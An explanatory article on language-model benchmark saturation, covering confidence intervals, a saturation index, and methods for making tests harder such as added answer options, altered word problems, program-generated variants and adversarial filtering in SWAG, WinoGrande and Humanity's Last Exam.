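# Adding harder questions to language model tests when benchmarks saturate

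## What is a benchmark, and when is it saturated?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to track how the models improve over time. Each question or task is called an item, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly every item right, so their scores are too close together to show which model is better. Evaluators often respond by adding harder items, or by picking items because current models fail them, which lowers accuracy. Another response, difficulty calibration, comes from educational testing. Evaluators estimate how hard each item is, usually with a family of statistical models called item response theory, and place the language models on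 a scale that should stay the same when the mix of items changes.

### Items, chance and ceilings

GPQA Diamond has gone from hard to saturated in under three years. It consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts in the field answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. Vals AI, a firm that tests models, uses a typical procedure for its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard. It asks each model to reason through the question and end with a sentence naming the letter of its answer. A program finds the letter and checks it against the answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct.

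A model that guesses blindly on a test with four options per question will get about 25%, which is called the chance level. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out in late 2023. That score is only about a fifth of the way from the chance level to a perfect score.

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that even the best possible model may never reach 100% on a benchmark, because some answers in the key may be wrong. The highest score a model can actually reach is the benchmark's ceiling, and usually nobody knows exactly what it is.

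### How much of a score is luck

The people who wrote GPQA Diamond could have written a different 198 questions of the same kind, and a given model would have done a little better or worse on those. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The evaluator wants to know the model's accuracy on the pool but sees only its accuracy on the draw. The typical distance between the two is the standard error. For items that are simply right or wrong it is

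SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of items. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the score gives a 95% confidence interval. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh items, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy.

A score of 90% on 198 items has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or about 0.021. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 4 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. With 10,000 items, the margin would be 0.6 points.

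The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate as scores approach 100%. As p approaches 1, the term p(1 − p) goes to zero, so a model that answers all of 20 questions correctly gets a margin of zero, even though 20 right answers don't prove that it never errs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the method on simulated benchmarks whose true accuracies they knew. With 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which still gives a sensible margin at 100%.

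*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports Wilson confidence intervals for CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, with an interval from 91% to 100%. Agents that missed one task scored 97.4%, with an interval from 86.8% to 99.5%. These intervals overlap so much that nobody could confidently rank the agents by accuracy.

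Items that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, carry less information than the same number of unrelated items. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one, which treats all items as unrelated. Comparing two models item by item on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, because models tend to miss the same items and much of the chance variation cancels out. If the results of two similar models correlate at 0.5, the variance of the difference is about half what it would be on two separate sets of items.

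*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### A definition of saturation

Some researchers have called a benchmark saturated when models reach human performance, others when scores stop rising. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores differ by no more than chance would produce and are approaching the benchmark's ceiling, as inferred from the scores observed so far. The definition leaves out human performance because good human baselines are rare and models can pass the human level while still differing measurably from one another.

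If only the first condition holds, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. The top models have similar scores below the ceiling, perhaps because they share a weakness, the measurement is too noisy, or the benchmark has faults. Stagnation can end without any change to the test. In conference slides also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as a case where a breakthrough in model design can separate the scores again. An evaluator who replaces a stagnated benchmark may therefore be discarding a test that would have distinguished between the next generation of models. In practice, stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart because reliable estimates of the noise and the ceiling seldom exist.

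### The saturation index, step by step

To turn the definition into a number, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a benchmark's leaderboard and compare the first, s₁, with the fifth, s₅. They begin with the standard error of the difference:

SE_Δ = √( [ s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅) ] / n_eff )

This is the ordinary formula for two independent scores, except that it replaces the number of items, n, with an "effective" number, n_eff, which is the square root of n by default. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. If the formula used n, the largest benchmarks would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever look saturated.

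Next they divide the gap between the scores by this standard error, which gives the normalised range:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

An R of 0.5 means that the gap is half as large as the typical noise. The last step turns R into an index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²)

If the five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. When R is 1, S is 0.37, and when R is 2, S is about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call S values of 0.7 or more "high" saturation and values of 0.9 or more "very high".

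Suppose that the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 items. The effective number of items is 100, so the standard error is √( (0.0736 + 0.09) / 100 ), or 0.040. The gap of 0.02 is about half the standard error (R = 0.49), and the index is exp(−0.24), or 0.78, which indicates high saturation. If all 10,000 items counted, the same scores would give a standard error of 0.0040, an R of 4.9 and an index of zero to ten decimal places, which would mean that the benchmark separates its top models easily.

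By ordinary sampling theory, the second answer is correct if the items are independent. A two-point gap on 10,000 items is almost five standard errors wide and very unlikely to be luck. Counting fewer items than a benchmark contains can be justified, for instance when the items come in groups, but the square root isn't based on any measurement of how much the items overlap. The formula also doesn't account for all the models having answered the same items, which would normally reduce the noise further. So an index of 0.78 doesn't establish that the top models are indistinguishable, and it isn't a probability. The index is more useful for ranking benchmarks by how close together their top scores are. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root to the full item count, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks remained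 in the same category.

Their own worked cases show how much depends on this choice. The last column below applies their formula with every item counted.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index, default | Index, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly refreshed questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
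| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues also give a yes-or-no test, in which the top models count as statistically alike if the gap between them is at most 1.96 standard errors. This threshold, an R of 1.96, corresponds to an index of about 0.02. With the default setting, all five benchmarks in the table have statistically alike top models, even Humanity's Last Exam, which they describe as strongly discriminating. When every item is counted, only LiveBench and MATH-500 have statistically alike top models.

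The index also doesn't check the second condition of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at that ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, even though its top models score around 79% and appear to have stagnated without saturating the benchmark. If anything, the formula gives the same gap a lower index when scores are near 100%, because p(1 − p) shrinks there. A two-point gap on 10,000 items gives an index of 0.92 if the scores are 52% and 50%, and 0.36 if they are 99% and 97%. *EvalSafetyGap* accordingly treats the result as evidence that the top systems' scores are compressed, without implying any particular raw score.

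These problems make little difference for GPQA Diamond. On September 1, 2026, the top five models on Vals AI's leaderboard scored between 93.94% and 95.45%, a gap of three questions out of 198. The index is about 0.97 by default. Counting all items lowers it to about 0.64, but the gap is still only two thirds of a standard error. The scores are also close to the maximum. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

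### How common saturation is

In an early study of saturation, Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public repository, and examined how the record score on each changed over time. Only about half the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Of 1,079 score histories long enough to analyse, 460 kept rising, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed flat for a while before a sudden jump.

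A line may be flat because methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or the benchmark has reached its ceiling, and we can't tell which from the shape of the curve. Ott and colleagues also estimated that the repository held only about a third of all record results, so some plateaus may just reflect missing data. The 241 late jumps show that a benchmark isn't necessarily finished just because results haven't improved lately.

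Akhtar and colleagues looked at far fewer benchmarks in more detail. From 61 reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025, they selected text-only benchmarks that had clear scoring rules, reasonably current leaderboards and use in at least five reports. They added others to fill gaps, for example in multilingual testing, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded the top five scores on each benchmark, along with properties such as its age, size, answer format and how its makers wrote the items.

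Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with at least 0.9. The claim that nearly half show saturation is based on those 29. Given how the index works, it would be safer to say that nearly half have tightly bunched top scores. Counting every item could only lower the number.

The study also examined which benchmark properties are associated with saturation. Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often (54.5% of those more than 60 months old, against 42.9% of those released within the previous 24 months), though this trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included all the properties, however, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. An age effect is plausible because developers have had longer to tune their models to older tests, and the questions have had longer to leak into training data, but the study cannot establish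 that this is the cause.

The finding that larger tests have lower indices needs a different caution. The formula includes the number of items, so a larger test automatically gets a lower index for the same pair of scores. More items do allow finer distinctions, but the correlation is not independent evidence of this.

Private test sets, whose questions the makers keep secret, showed no visible benefit, but the study compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones. Four cases can hardly show anything. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 15% and 85%. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel list the protective effect of secrecy among the myths that the study busts, but it seems fairer to say that the study leaves the question open.

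Benchmarks written by experts looked more resistant to saturation than crowdsourced ones, and a few older expert-written tests remain unsaturated. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks are also older on average, so age could explain some or all of the difference. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this confound, and also that many public leaderboards omit new models or score them under different conditions.

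### When saturation is good news

A saturated benchmark can be a success. If its items are sound and cover the skill its makers set out to measure, scores near the ceiling mean that the leading models can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is neutral in itself. Someone choosing a model to sort invoices may be satisfied that five models get nearly every invoice right, without needing to know which is best. Saturation is a problem when scores bunch together because the test is small or narrow, since equal scores then hide real differences between the models. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation worst on benchmarks with known flaws, where a high score can create false confidence that a model has mastered a skill.

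Many people who use benchmarks need to tell the leading models apart or see whether a new one is a real advance. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that evaluations help identify models that may require stronger safeguards, but a test on which every new model gets 95% can't show that one of them is much more capable than the rest. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), observes that tests intended to stay challenging for years now saturate within months. The usual response is to replace the old benchmark with a harder one, which Nadgir and colleagues call "retire-and-replace". For example, MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, gave way to MMLU-Pro.

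Harder questions can separate models with far fewer items than more questions of the same difficulty would require. On GPQA Diamond, an evaluator using the simple formula for independent scores would need about 1,700 questions to separate the first model from the fifth at their September 2026 scores, more than eight times as many as the benchmark has. All five models would answer most of the added questions correctly, so those questions would not help distinguish them. If the same two models scored 60% and 50% on harder questions, about 190 would be enough.

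## How do evaluators make a saturated test harder?

Evaluators can replace a test's easy questions, keep only its hardest tasks, alter its existing questions, or have a program write harder versions. Each method usually lowers scores, but for different reasons. The new questions may require more knowledge or longer reasoning, contain distracting material, or be harder to answer by guessing. Changes that make a test harder for models don't always make it harder for people.

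### Adding options and replacing easy questions

On a multiple-choice test, some of a model's score comes from lucky guesses. If the model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) / m

Adding answer options widens the gaps between models because weaker models gain more from guessing. A model that knows 80% of the answers scores 85% with four options, because it guesses a quarter of the remaining 20% correctly. With ten options it scores 82%. A model that knows only 20% of the answers drops further, from 40% to 28%. Two models that know 90% and 80% of the answers are 7.5 points apart with four options and 9 points apart with ten.

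MMLU had four options per question, and by mid-2024 the leading models all scored around 86% or 87% on it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built its successor, *MMLU-Pro*. They gave MMLU to eight small language models and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. This step is similar to but milder than adversarial filtering, which keeps only the questions that a chosen model gets wrong. They then added college-level science and mathematics problems from other collections, and had GPT-4-Turbo write more wrong options. Some of these new options could turn out to be correct, so another model looked for such cases and experts reviewed them. The finished test has 12,032 questions with 9.47 options on average.

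GPT-4o scored 87.4% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, and its lead over GPT-4-Turbo grew from 1 point to 9. By the formula above, a model that scores 87.4% with four options knows 83.2% of the answers and would score 84.9% with ten options. Fewer lucky guesses therefore account for only 2.5 points of GPT-4o's 14.8-point drop. The other 12.3 points must come from harder questions and more tempting wrong options.

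Much of the added difficulty seems to come from the reasoning the questions require. GPT-4o scored 19% higher on MMLU-Pro when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, whereas the same technique tended to lower models' scores on MMLU. Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's errors and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to miscalculation. People would probably find these questions harder too, because they also need the knowledge and are less likely to guess correctly when there are more options.

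A model can often rule out a few options and guess among the others, but the formula assumes that it either knows an answer or has no idea. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much ruling out options helps, without writing any new questions. They group several questions on one topic, pool all the options into a single list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer. A blind guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting five separate four-option questions all right. When the 20 options are pooled, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 ways to assign them, so the chance falls to about 1 in 1.9 million.

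On MMLU-Pro, pooling the answer options from three questions at a time lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 42.6% to 25.0%. Worse odds for blind guessing would explain only about 4 points of that 17.6-point drop, so the model had apparently gained a lot from ruling options out. When Eltahir and colleagues filled the pools on a reading test with unrelated answers, every text model scored at least as well as on the ordinary questions, so a longer list isn't in itself the problem.

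The strongest model in the study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, lost 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro, from 89.8% to 88.6%. Rebuilding the pools can move a score by up to 3 points, so this drop may be noise. Pooling spreads out the weaker models' scores but adds hardly any room for improvement at the top of MMLU-Pro. The 89.8% also underestimates what the best models can do, because models in this study had to answer without reasoning first. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists MMLU-Pro among the legacy evaluations in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its account of how it compares models.

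### Keeping or rebuilding the hardest tasks

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers across the field, from understanding dates to recommending films. In 2022, a group of researchers cut it down to 23 tasks, called BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they dropped tasks that had too few examples, had no human scores or were awkward to grade, and then dropped every task on which the best model beat the average human rater, which left tasks that were harder for models than for people. The last rule selects by model failure, but it applies to whole tasks, so a question that models found easy could stay in if it belonged to a difficult task. BIG-Bench Hard contains 6,511 questions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

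By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. No harder tasks were left to keep, so *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced all 23 with more difficult ones that test similar skills. It was also meant to fix weaknesses in the old tasks. Eight had only two possible answers, and some questions had shortcuts. For example, in a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, three line commands always meant a triangle.

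One old task tested whether a model knew the usual order of English adjectives. In its replacement, the model has to work out a new order from examples in an invented variant of English, then apply it. Other tasks involve large tables with errors, or long lists of objects to count. On average, the new questions are about six times as long as the old ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote answers about seven times as long, which suggests that the new questions take more reasoning.

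Kazemi and colleagues kept making each task harder until two reference models both scored below 70% on it. In one task, models had to decide whether a logical expression was true. Lengthening the expressions didn't make the task harder, because one reference model wrote a line of Python to evaluate them. The researchers then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate. They acknowledge that this process tailors the test to the reference models' weaknesses. If neither reference model had used Python, the final task might have been too easy for models that did.

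OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, got the best score on the new test, 44.8%. The best model not trained to reason this way got 9.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 90% on the old test because they are harmonic means, which fall sharply when a model does very badly on individual tasks. DeepSeek R1, for example, got 6.8%, although the ordinary average of its 23 task scores is about 35%. By share of all questions answered correctly, the top scores in the two groups were 54.2% and 23.9%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show what the best models can do now.

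Some of the failures came from length alone. On a few tasks, models wrote so much that their answers broke down before reaching a conclusion. People would also need longer for a table with 30 rows and 18 columns, but someone with a spreadsheet and enough time might well get it right. o3-mini's advantage over GPT-4o was largest in counting, planning and arithmetic, and smallest in humour, sarcasm and judgements about causes. This suggests that long problems become easier as models learn to reason for longer, and that some of the other tasks are hard for different reasons.

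Evaluators can also drop the easier part of a test. In its current overall index, Artificial Analysis uses 40 hard problems out of the 70 in CritPt v2, a benchmark of research-level physics. It runs each problem five times, and the result counts for 10% of the index. The first version of CritPt is already on the legacy list.

Removing the easier problems from a test changes models' scores without making the remaining problems any harder. Suppose a test has 30 easier problems and 40 hard ones. One model solves all the easier problems and 20 of the hard ones, so it scores 71% on the full test and 50% on the hard subset. A second model solves all the easier problems and 16 of the hard ones, so it scores 66% and 40%. The gap grows from 6 points to 10, but the models still differ by only four problems, so the evidence that the first is better is no stronger. The evaluator does avoid running 30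 problems that can't separate the two.

### Altering existing questions

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) made existing questions harder by adding a distracting sentence to the accompanying paragraphs. They used SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model reads a Wikipedia paragraph and picks out the words that answer a question. In one example, the model must name the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. After Jia and Liang appended a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model that had been right before changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

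To create such sentences, a program changes the names, numbers and other key words in the question, invents an answer of the right type, and combines the changed question and invented answer into a statement. Crowdworkers then correct the grammar and reject any sentence that conflicts with the true answer, leaving up to five sentences per question. In the main version of the test, the program tries all of them on the model and uses the one that produces the worst answer. The average F1 score of 16 models dropped from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match the correct ones, on a 100-point scale.

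People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because the test counted the worst of several attempts. Someone who gets 4% of questions wrong has about an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in five tries. Jia and Liang therefore ran a second version, which adds one of the sentences at random without querying the model. People scored 89.2 on it, a loss of only 3.4 points, while the 16 models averaged about 46.6, a loss of nearly 29. The added difficulty here was a distraction that affected models far more than people. But the models were small systems built for this one task, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

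In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh et al. (2024) altered questions in several ways, which makes it easier to see what each change does. They started with 100 word problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, turned each into a template whose names and numbers could vary, and generated 50 versions of it. For harder sets, they added one or two clauses that affect the answer. In a problem about the price of a phone call, the added clauses lower the rate again after 25 minutes and then discount a large bill. For another set, called NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five were smaller than average, and several models wrongly subtracted those five.

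| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One relevant clause | Two relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Adding relevant clauses to a question makes the reasoning longer, which cut the small Gemma model's score by about half but barely lowered o1-preview's. Adding an irrelevant clause sharply lowered every model's score. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't do genuine logical reasoning.

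The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than it first looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that experiment on 20 of the original models, using a statistical method that accounts for the relatedness of the 50 versions of a problem. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the original problems, which explained the change in four of the eight.

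More recent models don't show the effect on these problems. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on GSM8K and on new versions of its problems. The models averaged 94.9% on the originals and 95.2% on the new versions. Similarly, *MathRobust-LV* (2025) found that rewording school mathematics problems lowered smaller models' accuracy by 9–11%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro remained comparatively stable.

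The effect of irrelevant clauses has held up better, at least for smaller or older models. Because the added length alone might explain the errors, Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, compared distracting clauses with neutral ones of the same length that contained the same numbers. They then traced the errors inside Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to the stage at which the model chooses which calculations to do. Strengthening one group of the model's components at that stage corrected about half the failures, so distraction seems to be a large part of the problem. In *DAGGER* (2026), a study of word problems in Bengali, reasoning models still lost 14 to 20 points when the problems contained irrelevant information.

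Irrelevant information can also trouble people. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) cites research showing that it disrupts arithmetic for inattentive children. Some NoOp problems might confuse even an attentive adult. In one, the task is to find how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably wonder why it is there.

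Other alterations make a problem harder for models and easier for people. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) describes problems in which several workers make products together, so the total depends on the number of workers. The researchers changed the activity to walking together, where the number of people doesn't affect the distance covered. People found the new problems easier, but the models' accuracy fell considerably. In just over half of the wrong answers, the models still included the number of people in the calculation. The mathematics had become simpler, so the difficulty came from the new problems' resemblance to a familiar one.

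### Generating harder versions by program

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote their templates by hand, which would take much longer for competition mathematics. VeRA automates this with a language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, which turns an existing problem into a template with gaps, a program that fills the gaps with suitable values, and another program that calculates the answer. If Alice has n apples and gives k to Bob, the answer program returns n − k. To make the problem harder, GPT-5 might have Alice buy m more apples afterwards and change the answer program to return n − k + m. Since the program does the calculation, GPT-5 doesn't have to solve the problems it writes.

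The answer program may run without errors and still be wrong, for instance because it calculates something other than what the question asks. When only names and values change, VeRA checks that the program reproduces the known answer with the original values. A harder version has no known answer, so GPT-5 also acts as a judge. It receives the question five times, twice with the program's answer and three times with an altered one, and must classify at least four of the five correctly. Random guessing would pass 19% of the time, so this is useful but limited evidence. In a trial with 50 problems, the rule accepted one bad problem and rejected three good ones. A stricter rule, requiring all five to be correct, accepted no bad problems but rejected 14 good ones.

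Finally, six experts solved the problems without seeing the code. They approved all 220 competition problems in which only values and wording had changed, but only 1,733 (75%) of the 2,299 harder ones. Some questions had two possible readings, and some answer programs mishandled special cases. After repairs, the total rose to 2,187. The problems that failed the experts' first review had all passed the automatic checks, so an evaluator can't safely skip expert review.

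Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 14 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The 16 models averaged 84.9% on the original problems and 68.7% on the harder versions. When GPT-5 also chose the version it judged hardest from up to five versions of each problem, the average dropped to 58.6%.

Much of the first drop may have little to do with difficulty. On all 30 AIME problems from 2024, new values and wording alone lowered the average from 84.5% to 70.3%, almost as low as the 68.7% on the harder versions, though the comparison is approximate because the two sets of problems differ. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop on the 30 problems to familiarity, because the AIME problems have circulated widely online. The same changes lowered the average by only 1 point on Beyond-AIME, a less widely used benchmark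 of similar or greater difficulty. The further drop of 10 points, when GPT-5 chose the hardest versions, is better evidence of added difficulty, since all the versions were equally new to the models. However, GPT-5 was also one of the 16 models tested. The experts solved the problems to check the answers, but that doesn't show how difficult people in general would find them.

The method works best on tests that are nearly saturated. On Beyond-AIME, the "harder" versions barely changed the average score, which was 59.5% compared with 58.3% on the originals. On AMO-Bench, which has olympiad-style problems, the average rose from 31.8% to 44.6%. An olympiad problem may depend on an insight that is difficult to turn into a program, so a version with a computable answer may be solvable by trying every case. The judge is also more likely to reject the most difficult problems, because it can't verify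 their answers. AMO-Bench's problems had also been filtered to challenge strong models, so newly written problems of the same kind would tend to be easier.

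## How does removing the questions that models can answer work?

The makers of AMO-Bench kept their test hard by filtering out problems that strong models could solve. This method, adversarial filtering, doesn't require a theory of what makes a question difficult, only a model to try the questions on, called the adversary model or simply the adversary. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a pool of candidate questions, much larger than the finished test.
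2. Have the adversary answer every question in the pool.
3. Remove the questions it gets right, or replace the part of each question that gave the answer away.
4. Retrain the adversary or choose a stronger one, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until its accuracy stops falling.
5. Ask people to check the remaining questions, because a model also "fails" when the official answer is wrong.

Some evaluators go through the cycle many times, and others test each question only once.

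### SWAG and HellaSwag

Rowan Zellers and colleagues introduced adversarial filtering in 2018 with SWAG, a test of 113,000 questions about everyday situations. The model reads the caption of a video clip and the beginning of the next caption, and chooses among four endings. In one question, a woman takes a seat at a piano. The right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and one wrong ending is that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

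The right endings came from the real captions, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The language models of 2018 left telltale patterns in their text, so a program could have learned to spot them and chosen the human-written ending without understanding the scene. To prevent this, the researchers generated many more wrong endings than they needed. They split the questions at random into two parts and trained an adversary on one part to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other part, they looked for wrong endings that the adversary rejected easily and swapped them for more convincing ones from the pool. Then they trained a new adversary on a fresh split, because an adversary can memorise the endings it trained on.

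People scored 88% on the finished test, and the best model scored 59%. About two months later, Google's new language model BERT reached 86%.

In 2019, Zellers and colleagues investigated how BERT had done so well. When they hid the opening of each question, leaving only the four endings, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 74.8%, still far above the 25% expected from random guessing. BERT was mostly detecting differences between human and machine writing that the weaker adversaries had not detected.

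The researchers then built a successor, HellaSwag, choosing wrong endings that fooled BERT itself. They generated these endings with a better model, OpenAI's first GPT, and added longer passages from the how-to site WikiHow. The new questions were much harder for models but not for people. People scored 95.6%, higher than on SWAG, while BERT scored 47.3%. BERT's low score is partly a product of the filtering. But the best model on SWAG when that test was released scored only 33.3% on HellaSwag, and it had played no part in the filtering.

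### AFLite and WinoGrande

Retraining a large model for every round of filtering takes a lot of computation, so Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues developed AFLite, a method that needs less, for their 2019 test WinoGrande. Each question is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. The format comes from an older test with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", where the reader has to work out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Crowdworkers wrote the new sentences, and they sometimes gave the answer away through word associations. For example, if one of two animals is described as a predator and the blank is followed by "is fierce", a program can pick the right animal by associating "predator" with "fierce", without understanding the sentence.

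AFLite removes such questions in rounds. First, a language model called RoBERTa, which the researchers had trained on 6,000 questions they then set aside, converts each remaining question into a list of numbers. These numbers stay fixed. In each round, the researchers train 64 simple classifiers on different random samples of the questions. A classifier of this kind can only add up the numbers with different weights. Each one predicts the answers to the questions outside its own sample, and the researchers calculate

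predictability = correct predictions / all predictions

for every question. They remove up to 500 of the questions with a predictability above 0.75, and stop when a round finds fewer than 500 such questions. Of about 44,000 questions, the filtered part of WinoGrande contains 12,282.

The argument for AFLite is that simple classifiers can't reason, so if they consistently predict a question's answer correctly, the question must contain a clue that gives the answer away. This is only partly convincing, because the classifiers work from numbers that RoBERTa produces to represent the text. If those numbers capture a sentence's meaning, they may also encode the right answer, and a simple classifier could extract it. AFLite would then remove a good question because it is easy.

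| Test | Chance level | People | Best model at release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG (2018) | 25% | 88% | 59% | 86% (BERT, 2018) |
| HellaSwag (2019) | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% (BERT) | 95.3% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| WinoGrande (2019) | 50% | 94.0% | 79.1% (RoBERTa) | 96.1% (ST-MoE, 2022) |

All three tests are now obsolete for frontier models. GPT-4 matched the human score on HellaSwag in 2023. Google's ST-MoE had passed the human score on WinoGrande a year earlier, after training on the test's practice questions. Neither test does much to distinguish today's best models, though both can still be useful for comparing small ones.

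### Building Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known recent test built by removing questions that models can answer. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025. According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, had the idea after a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought existing tests such as MMLU were too easy.

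HLE's questions require expert knowledge, whereas SWAG's need only common sense. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question made it into the test could also become a co-author of the paper.

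Several frontier models tried to answer each question before it reached a human reviewer. About three quarters of the final questions ask for a short exact answer, such as a number or a name, and all the models had to get these wrong. For multiple-choice questions, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the test's official leaderboard, describes a looser rule, under which the models together could do no better than random chance.

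The looser rule allows for lucky guesses. If five models guess blindly on a question with five options, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so requiring all five to fail would remove two thirds of the questions that none of the models could answer. Allowing one correct answer keeps 74% of these questions, but it can also keep a question that one model can answer without guessing and the other four can't.

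The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions. Contributors could revise a question and try again, so one question could account for several attempts. The figures therefore don't show that the models could answer four fifths of what experts know.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the 13,000 questions against a common set of criteria and suggested improvements. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers decided which to accept. This left 2,700 public questions and a separate private set.

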